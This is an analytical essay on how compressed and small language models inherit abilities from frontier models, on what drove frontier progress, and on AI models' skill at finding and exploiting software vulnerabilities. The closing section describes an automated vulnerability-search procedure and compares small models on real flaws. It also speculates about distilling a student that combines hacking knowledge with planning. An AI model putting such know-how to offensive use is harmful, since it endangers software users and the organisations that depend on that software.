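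Even a free teacher takes compute to run. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so running a teacher ten times larger than the student takes over three times as much compute as training the student. A developer who saves the teacher's probabilities can use them to train several students without running the teacher again.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improves, the student's loss first falls and then rises, because the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. They call this the capacity gap. A small model therefore can't keep improving just because frontier models do. These experiments measured loss on ordinary text, however, so they don't show when a teacher becomes too strong for a student that learns from written reasoning.

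### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization typically reduces this to 8, 4 or 3 after training. A model with N parameters of b bits each takes up N × b / 8 bytes, so 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. That is still slightly too large for a top gaming graphics card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. A 32-billion-parameter model shrinks from 64 gigabytes to 16 at 4 bits and fits comfortably. Quantization also makes a model faster, because computers often spend more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them.

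The simplest method is rounding. With b bits there are 2ᵇ possible values, so if the computer spreads them evenly between the smallest and largest parameter, the gap between neighbouring values is

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Suppose a set of parameters runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Four bits allow 16 values, 0.02 apart, so a parameter of 0.037 is rounded to 0.03. Three bits allow only 8 values, about 0.043 apart, so the largest possible rounding error more than doubles.

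One unusually large parameter can make the rounding less accurate. If a single parameter in the set were 1.5, the 4-bit values would be 0.11 apart, and all the ordinary parameters would be rounded to four of them. Quantization programs therefore divide the parameters into small groups, commonly of 128, and calculate a separate gap for each. Storing a 16-bit gap for every group adds only about 1 gigabyte to the 70-billion-parameter model. More sophisticated methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to find the rounding that changes the model's calculations least.

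### How much damage rounding does

Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually preserves most of its accuracy on reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues quantized DeepSeek's distilled models and found that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 47.4% on five reasoning tests at 4 bits, compared with 48.7% at full precision. At 3 bits, its average fell to 38.1% with the better of two methods. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model, which scored 45.6% on AIME at both 16 and 4 bits but 30.0% at 3. However, *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that 4-bit quantization significantly lowered the scores of a reasoning model called L1 on AIME, GPQA and law-school entrance questions.

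Quantization harms hard reasoning most, especially in small models. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on six reasoning tests and three general ones. At 3 bits, the small model lost between 5 and 27 points on the reasoning tests, depending on the quantization method, but only 1 to 3 points on the general ones. The larger model lost between 0 and 10 points on reasoning. In the worst case, the small model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 77% to 20%, while its score on a test of everyday common sense fell from 50% to 48%. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found that smaller models lost more, and that quantization often left them unable to solve any AIME problems.

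Small errors add up over a long solution, so compression is hardest on the long tasks where large models already have the biggest lead.

Quantization saves memory, but quantized models can also take longer to reach an answer, which can offset some of the saving in compute. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit models usually wrote slightly longer reasoning, often repeating themselves, and that 3-bit models could write several times as much. With one 3-bit method, the small model's average answer to simple programming problems grew from about 4,700 tokens to nearly 50,000. On another test, the 4-bit version took 292 seconds and the original took 285, although quantization normally made generating each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

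Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, identified what could be a more basic limit. They fitted the extra loss from quantizing a finished model with the formula

δ = C × (D^g / N^h) × e^(−P/k)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization, and C, g, h and k are fitted constants. The damage rises exponentially as bits are removed. Since g and h are nearly equal, it also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, so quantization should do more damage to small models trained on a lot of extra text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 107 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's 20. If g and h were both 0.5, quantization would do about ten times as much damage to it as to a model trained at Chinchilla's ratio. In the smallest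 models, more training text eventually made the quantized version worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more.

Kumar and colleagues' largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and later evidence from bigger models points to a different cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the damage from quantization at hundreds of points during the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end of training. The researchers also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens and found similar damage in all of them. They argue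 that the earlier study mixed up the effects of more text and of the learning-rate schedule, much as the first scaling laws for language models had. A developer can reduce the damage by changing the schedule or by averaging the parameters of several versions of a model. The limit therefore looks less fundamental than Kumar and colleagues feared.

Developers can also round the parameters during training, so that the model adapts to the rounding. A model trained this way behaves like a somewhat smaller model at full precision. Kumar and colleagues write its effective size as N × (1 − e^(−P/k)), with k again a fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar idea for models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. Using fewer bits per parameter lets developers fit more parameters in the same memory. Sixteen gigabytes can hold 8 billion parameters at 16 bits or 32 billion at 4 bits, and Liu and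 colleagues found that larger quantized models gave a better balance of accuracy and speed than smaller ones at full precision.

### Removing parameters

Pruning deletes the parameters that contribute least to a model's output, or removes whole sections of the network. Scattered deletions save memory and time only if the software and hardware can skip the gaps, so removing whole sections is often more practical. Developers usually train a pruned model further to recover some of its lost ability. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) treats pruning and quantization the same way, since both make a model behave like a smaller, uncompressed one. By that account, pruning can remove little-used parameters, but it can't shrink a model indefinitely without reducing its ability.

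### Small models reason better than they remember

A small model's size strictly limits how much it can store. Seven billion parameters at 4 bits each hold 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes, and no training method can fit more information into them. Their capacity for factual knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) call knowledge capacity, must be lower still, because the same parameters also have to handle grammar, programming and everything else. Facts take up a lot of this space because a model can't work out the boiling point of one chemical from an unrelated fact about another, whereas it can use one method of solving equations on millions of problems.

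DeepSeek's distilled models fit this pattern. The 1.5-billion-parameter model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, on both mathematics tests, but scored 34% on graduate-level science questions, where Claude scored 65% and guessing would give 25%. The 32-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter one on AIME (72.6% to 70.0%) but scored lower on the science questions (62.1% to 65.2%). Part of the pattern has another explanation, because DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students on base models that specialised in mathematics, and science questions require reasoning as well as knowledge.

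Lian and colleagues' 2026 results allow a cleaner comparison. At full precision, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.5% on the reasoning tests and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 74.8%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, they scored 60% and 80%. The larger model is a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters, so it does less arithmetic per token than the smaller one. Its advantage comes mostly from extra storage and appears mainly on MMLU-Pro. Each test used only 100 questions (30 for AIME), but the 20-point gap on MMLU-Pro is too large to be chance.

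A small model can search documents or the internet for facts it lacks. This helps when people have written the facts down clearly, but less when the user doesn't know what to look for. Compression should therefore spread dangerous skills that rely on reasoning and checkable results, such as finding security bugs, more easily than skills that need broad specialist knowledge.

### More ability per parameter

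Small models have improved quickly. Xiao and colleagues (2025) call the growth in ability per parameter the "densing law". In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model from January 2025 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, 74% on MMLU-Pro and 41 on a general index. Four months later, a DeepSeek model with about 8 billion parameters scored 61%, 74% and 42 on the same measures. The smaller model was distilled from a newer version of R1 and used a newer Qwen base model, so the fourfold reduction in size came from progress in both.

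In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag could be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

This objection has some force. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, far above the 31% scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Yet on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, Phi-4 was rated slightly lower, at 1,258 points against GPT-4's 1,275. Votes partly reflect style, so they don't prove that GPT-4 was more capable, but users would not have found Phi-4 as much of an improvement as its GPQA Diamond score suggests.

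New test questions are a better check, because nobody could have trained on them. DeepSeek's R1 solved 80% of the AIME 2024 problems and 75% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training. The drop was modest, so most of R1's mathematical ability was genuine. A student model that has only imitated solutions might lose more on unfamiliar problems.

### Can a compressed model do something its teacher can't?

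None of DeepSeek's students outscored R1 in single attempts on any of the tests the company reported. When both models were scored by majority vote over many attempts, the 70-billion-parameter student tied with R1 on AIME at 86.7%. Quantized models sometimes score a point or two higher than the originals, but with tests this small that is probably luck. Even the network that recognised 3s without having seen one was trained by a teacher that could already recognise them well.

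Students sometimes outperform their teachers. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student as large as its teacher can match or exceed it, and Busbridge and colleagues saw students overtake weaker teachers. In these cases the student was no smaller than the teacher or was otherwise the better learner, so compression doesn't explain the improvement. The students also got better at a task their teachers could already do, rather than acquiring a new ability.

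A student trained on several teachers together can outperform any one of them. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition networks of the same size. A single network identified 58.9% of the short sound segments correctly, and the averaged predictions of all ten identified 61.1%. One student trained on that average reached 60.8%. If this also worked for teachers with different skills, someone could train a small model that combined one teacher's knowledge of software flaws with another's ability to plan, a dangerous combination that neither teacher had.

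Further training after distillation is a more direct way for a student model to surpass its teacher. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning could substantially improve its students, but left that work to others. A 7-billion-parameter student that already solves over half of AIME problems produces many correct solutions to reinforce, whereas DeepSeek's early 7-billion-parameter model, trained without a teacher, made no meaningful progress. On a narrow task where a computer can check the results, such a student might eventually do better than its teacher. The new ability would then come from reinforcement learning, which distillation had made affordable for a small developer.

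## What drove progress in the strongest models

Compressed models get most of their abilities from stronger ones, so the strongest models are the place to look for the origin of new abilities. Researchers disagree about what drove progress in those models. In February 2026, a study of 809 models attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Part of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because the two sides counted different things as scale.

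### The case for scale

For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, three MIT researchers led by Matthias Mertens collected scores on MMLU-Pro for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where y is a model's score, corrected for guessing. C is the model's training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule. The period term measures improvements in methods that all developers shared, and the developer term measures a company's own advantage. The remainder is specific to each model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

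The period term rose by 0.69 between the first year of the data and the last nine months. Dividing that by 0.79 gives about 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so the shared improvement in methods had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute.

Compute at the frontier grew far more than that. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with an estimated 5,000 times the compute. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared methods contributed +0.7, the developers' own methods +0.3, and the remainder -1.3. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

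The headline figure of 80% to 90% instead measures compute's share of a model's overall performance, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Calculating this share requires a baseline that counts as zero performance, and the published numbers are consistent with a baseline at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute of a tiny research model. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects how much better the leading models are than tiny ones, and few people doubt that compute explains most of that gap.

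Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. It fell almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better methods do less to advance the frontier than to bring existing capabilities to smaller models.

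However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens with distillation. By the 6ND rule, the retraining alone took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is almost exactly the study's figure, so the study seems to leave out the original model's training, which took several hundred times as much compute. The 50-fold fall is therefore a poor measure of how much more efficient training from scratch became, though it is still a fair measure of the compute a developer needs when a suitable larger model already exists.

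### How far the result depends on its data

Llama 2 70B is an odd starting point because GPT-4, released four months earlier in March 2023, was much stronger. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the comparison started with GPT-4, the increase in training compute to GPT-4.5 would be about 200-fold instead of 5,000-fold.

Llama 2 70B was also unusually good for its compute. By the study's coefficients, it scored as well as a typical Meta model with more than ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored only as well as a typical OpenAI model with a quarter of its compute. This contrast produces the −1.3 in the remainder.

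GPT-4.5 may also have done poorly because it used less compute than Mertens and colleagues assumed. OpenAI has not published the figure, so the researchers used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They consider estimates like this very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on such estimates, compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier.

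The equation also gives compute the same effect at every scale, but the effect appears smaller among larger models. An appendix reports separate results for the 61 larger models from major developers, where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise, or about 70%. The gain from shared methods in this group would be worth about 50 times the compute, up from 7.5. These numbers are imprecise because the group is small, but the larger models are the relevant ones for a claim about the frontier.

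The choice of benchmark seems to matter less. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compute accounted for about 75% of frontier performance at the start and 73% at the end. Shared methods had the same effect as using 11 times the compute. Differences between models were larger too, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. But both benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, unlike a long task such as breaking into a network, and MMLU-Pro in particular tests the kind of factual knowledge that large models store best.

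The study's most serious limitation is that Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute those models used while answering. They report that adding these models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although compute remains the largest factor. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and it outscores GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The study therefore ends just as a different way of improving models was starting to produce results.

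### More ability from the same base model

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without giving it any new information. For example, a base model might check its work in only 5% of its attempts at a set of problems. Suppose it solves 60% of them when it checks and 10% when it doesn't, or 12.5% overall. Because checking helps, 24% of the successful attempts include it. If the developer trains the model to imitate its successes, it will check 24% of the time and solve 22% of the problems. After two more rounds, it will check 92% of the time and solve 56%.

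Real training algorithms are more gradual and also learn from failures, but the principle is the same. The process can also extend what a model can do. Once the model routinely checks its work, it may start to solve problems it almost never solved before, and it can then learn from those successes. Reinforcement learning needs a few successes to start with, so a stronger base model gives it more to learn from.

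Inference compute instead helps by letting a model do more arithmetic before it answers. A model with 32 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹³ operations to write a 300-token answer, and 100 times as many to write 30,000 tokens of reasoning. To do that much arithmetic in 300 tokens, a model would need 3.2 trillion active parameters. Training a model 100 times larger takes 10,000 times the compute under Chinchilla's rule, which increases training text in proportion to model size.

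More computation improves a model's ability when the model uses it to write down intermediate results, build on them and go back when something looks wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 30-step problem 40% of the time. If it also checks its work and fixes two-thirds of its mistakes, that rises to 74%.

Reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning work best together, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well. Pretraining loss reflects neither. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that written-out reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

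Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly divides the work into pretraining, which gives a model knowledge, later training, which lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, such as tools, which lets it apply the knowledge. This is a useful first approximation, although the checking example suggests that later training can do somewhat more than give access to knowledge the model already has.

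The timing of recent progress suggests that reinforcement learning made a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers started to focus on reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

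Different companies sped up at different times, which strengthens the case. A recent entry in the blog series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then held the lead for a while. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The simplest explanation, in this view, is that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same boost, but Anthropic got it later. This is plausible but unproven, because the data are sparse and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research.

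### What the loss curves add

Until recently outsiders could only guess how much of this progress came from better base models. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. For four OpenAI models, both the loss and a score on Anthropic's capability index are public:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Capability score |
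|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

The third column converts the loss L into a geometric mean probability, e^(−L). GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. If a point on Anthropic's index represents about as much progress as one on Epoch AI's, 22 points is a year and a half of progress at the frontier, even at the faster rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

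Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so one can meaningfully compare how fast their loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

OpenAI's loss curve was almost flat for years after GPT-4. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, but more than two years later o3 was only 0.01 below GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it. The post concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model.

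These losses also indicate how GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 compare in training compute. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-4.5, so its developers presumably had methods at least as good. Its base model was still clearly worse at predicting text, probably because it was trained with less compute. This agrees with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning than from larger base models. The inference isn't certain, because a small model trained on a great deal of extra text can use a lot of compute and still have a fairly high loss.

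The frontier comparison by Mertens and colleagues has an awkward endpoint, GPT-4.5, which is the only OpenAI model of those years whose gains came mainly from size. If they had ended with o1, they could not have attributed its lead to a larger pretraining run, because its base model was no better than GPT-4o's and hardly better than GPT-4's.

Pretraining still matters. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Such a model gives the correct token a typical probability of 47%, against 40% for GPT-4. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer who knows that the next model will reach 0.70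 can't tell from this whether it will be able to break into a well-defended network.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

The drop to 0.76 was recent and fast. METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding its unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast as before. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the reduction that the new rate produces in nine months would have taken more than five years.

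The factor of seven is uncertain. The data cover only 13 models, and only a few of them can have come after the break. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the post expresses doubt about this.

A change in how the models split text into tokens could also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If a text has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 900. A scheme that splits the same text into 900 longer tokens would raise the average to 1.00, even if the model predicted the text equally well. Without a correction, the switch would hide some of the improvement made before 2026 and exaggerate the later speed-up. If the earlier rate had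 been 0.044 a year, the speed-up would be a factor of about three and a half. But the 2024 change can't explain why loss fell so much in 2026.

The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, so a model can do better on it without getting better at predicting text in general. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that improve pretraining. Raising this proportion would probably lower a model's loss on a test made of code.

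Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it largely matches what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied the methods it had accumulated over two years, and trained on computing power it had not been able to use well before. Scale and efficiency would both have contributed to the jump, which would have brought OpenAI to where it might have been without the earlier failures.

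Anthropic's curve gives reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models on the curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. If Anthropic had no similar backlog, the cause may be something both companies discovered in 2026. Commenters on LessWrong suspect new pretraining methods with about the same effect as tripling the compute, but they are guessing from the same curves.

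Progress on general capability indices did not speed up in 2026, although the loss curve did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a skill that loss doesn't measure. The suggestion comes from a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. If it is right, overall progress could have been steady while its sources changed. In 2024 and 2025, models would have got much better at long reasoning while their base models did not improve, and in 2026 more of the gain would have come from better base models.

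Raschka would like the losses plotted against training FLOP instead of release date. Neither company has published such a plot, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs.

### How much compute Anthropic's models took

Anthropic gave one figure for compute, saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. In a post the same day, another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more compute. He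 also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their data.

Most of the 2026 Claude models appear to have overtaken GPT-4.5 with much less compute, which is strong evidence that efficiency drove progress. If the outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is roughly right, it took at least 40 times as much as they did. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 took about four times as much. If compute had been developers' main constraint, they could not have overtaken GPT-4.5 with less of it.

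But "most" may not include the strongest models. In the discussion that backslashN started on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that the first Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's disclosure therefore doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, needed exceptional scale.

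If Nesov's guesses are right, developers may not need that exceptional scale for long. New methods that made training three times as compute-efficient would let a developer reproduce the first Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of this year's Claude models used less than that.

The count for a smaller Claude model may also omit computation that helped produce it. Nesov speculates that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's efficiency depended on a larger training run that isn't included in its own count, as with Minitron 4B.

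Two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can also need very different amounts of hardware, and so differ in cost, because chips do arithmetic faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. They are typically twice as fast, and by Nesov's figures more than four times as fast on Nvidia's newest hardware. Anthropic hasn't said which number format its figure refers to.

### Why the explanations differ

Each explanation fits part of the record. Mertens and colleagues compared models without long reasoning up to March 2025, and the best of these used the most compute. Kaplan and McCandlish described a period when reinforcement learning had become a major source of progress, at a company that had used it well. The two sides also addressed different questions. The regression mainly addresses why one model outperforms another, in data where a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much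 as one at the 5th. Kaplan's statement is about why this year's models outperform those of earlier years.

Sources also differ on whether reinforcement learning counts as scale or as a better method. In OpenAI's loss data, it accounts for the improvement that larger base models can't explain, so it looks like a better method. But Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP includes the computation used for it, so there it counts as scale.

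Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same data, because certain methods give most of their benefit only at scale. If a model scores 100 on some index, it might score 110 with more compute alone, 105 with new methods alone, and 130 with both. Compute then contributes 10 of the 30 added points if it is counted first, but 25 if the methods are counted first. Scale's share of the same improvement is either 33% or 83%, and both answers are correct, because 15 of the points come only from the combination.

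Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues indicate that the largest historical efficiency gains grew with compute, including the advantage of transformers over LSTMs. A regression with a single effect for compute will attribute much of such a gain to scale. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute became more effective over their study period and found no significant change. This is some evidence against a large bias in their result, but the period covers only two and a half years and begins well after the switch to transformers.

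To predict dangerous capabilities, it is useful to ask what would have happened without reinforcement learning or without a strong base model. Without reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have had GPT-4o's base model but not o3. Without a base model of roughly that quality, reinforcement learning would have had fewer successes to build on. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests that a company could advance the frontier for two years while its base models hardly improved, though not that it could have done so from a much weaker starting point.

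### The compute behind better methods

Better methods also take computation to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of research in which

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers supply ideas and need computation to test them. If AI assistants double a company's effective labour, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. It becomes twice as fast only if the company also doubles its research compute. With the same staff and ten times the research compute, a company would progress 2.8 times as fast.

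METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents in the equation Tadepalli uses are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on that particular equation.

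A final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore be a small part of the computation used to develop a new model. This also explains how Kaplan could credit algorithms with most of the recent progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The experiments behind a new method may take far more computation than most developers can afford, but a rival that learns the method doesn't have to repeat them.

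## Cyberattack skills in large and small models

General capability scores don't show whether a particular dangerous skill needs a frontier model, but a dispute that began in April 2026 produced more direct evidence about hacking. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. Later tests suggest both companies were partly right, because some hacking tasks need a much stronger model than others.

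### What Anthropic reported

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One vulnerability, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

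The biggest change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in writing exploits, while the ability to find weaknesses improved less. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded crashes on five levels of severity. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

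The search procedure was simple. Anthropic put the model on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then searched different files, running the program to test possible vulnerabilities, and a final copy checked what they reported. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

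Outsiders could check only a little of this at first, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic kept them secret. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Anthropic has not published the size or training compute of Mythos Preview. The leaked draft that Fortune quoted described a tier larger than Opus, and Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, although a high price can also reflect scarce hardware. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its staff made important research advances, whose details it keeps private, without much help from AI. According to the post, more training compute was probably a factor too. Carlini and colleagues write that the model's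 cyberattack skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train for them. The case fits the view that general progress produces dangerous capabilities, but it can't show how much of that progress came from scale.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was 2 to 3 months ahead.

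The evidence was weaker for finding vulnerabilities. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so they may have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than those earlier tools.

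### What small models recognised

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested eight cheaper models on one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the operating system FreeBSD. He gave each model the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, explained what it did and which of its inputs came from the network, and asked the model to assess its security. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight spotted the flaw, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

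After Fort published this result, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested seven of the models on both versions, usually three times each. The table also gives his grades for their analysis of the OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler.

| Model | Active parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
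|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
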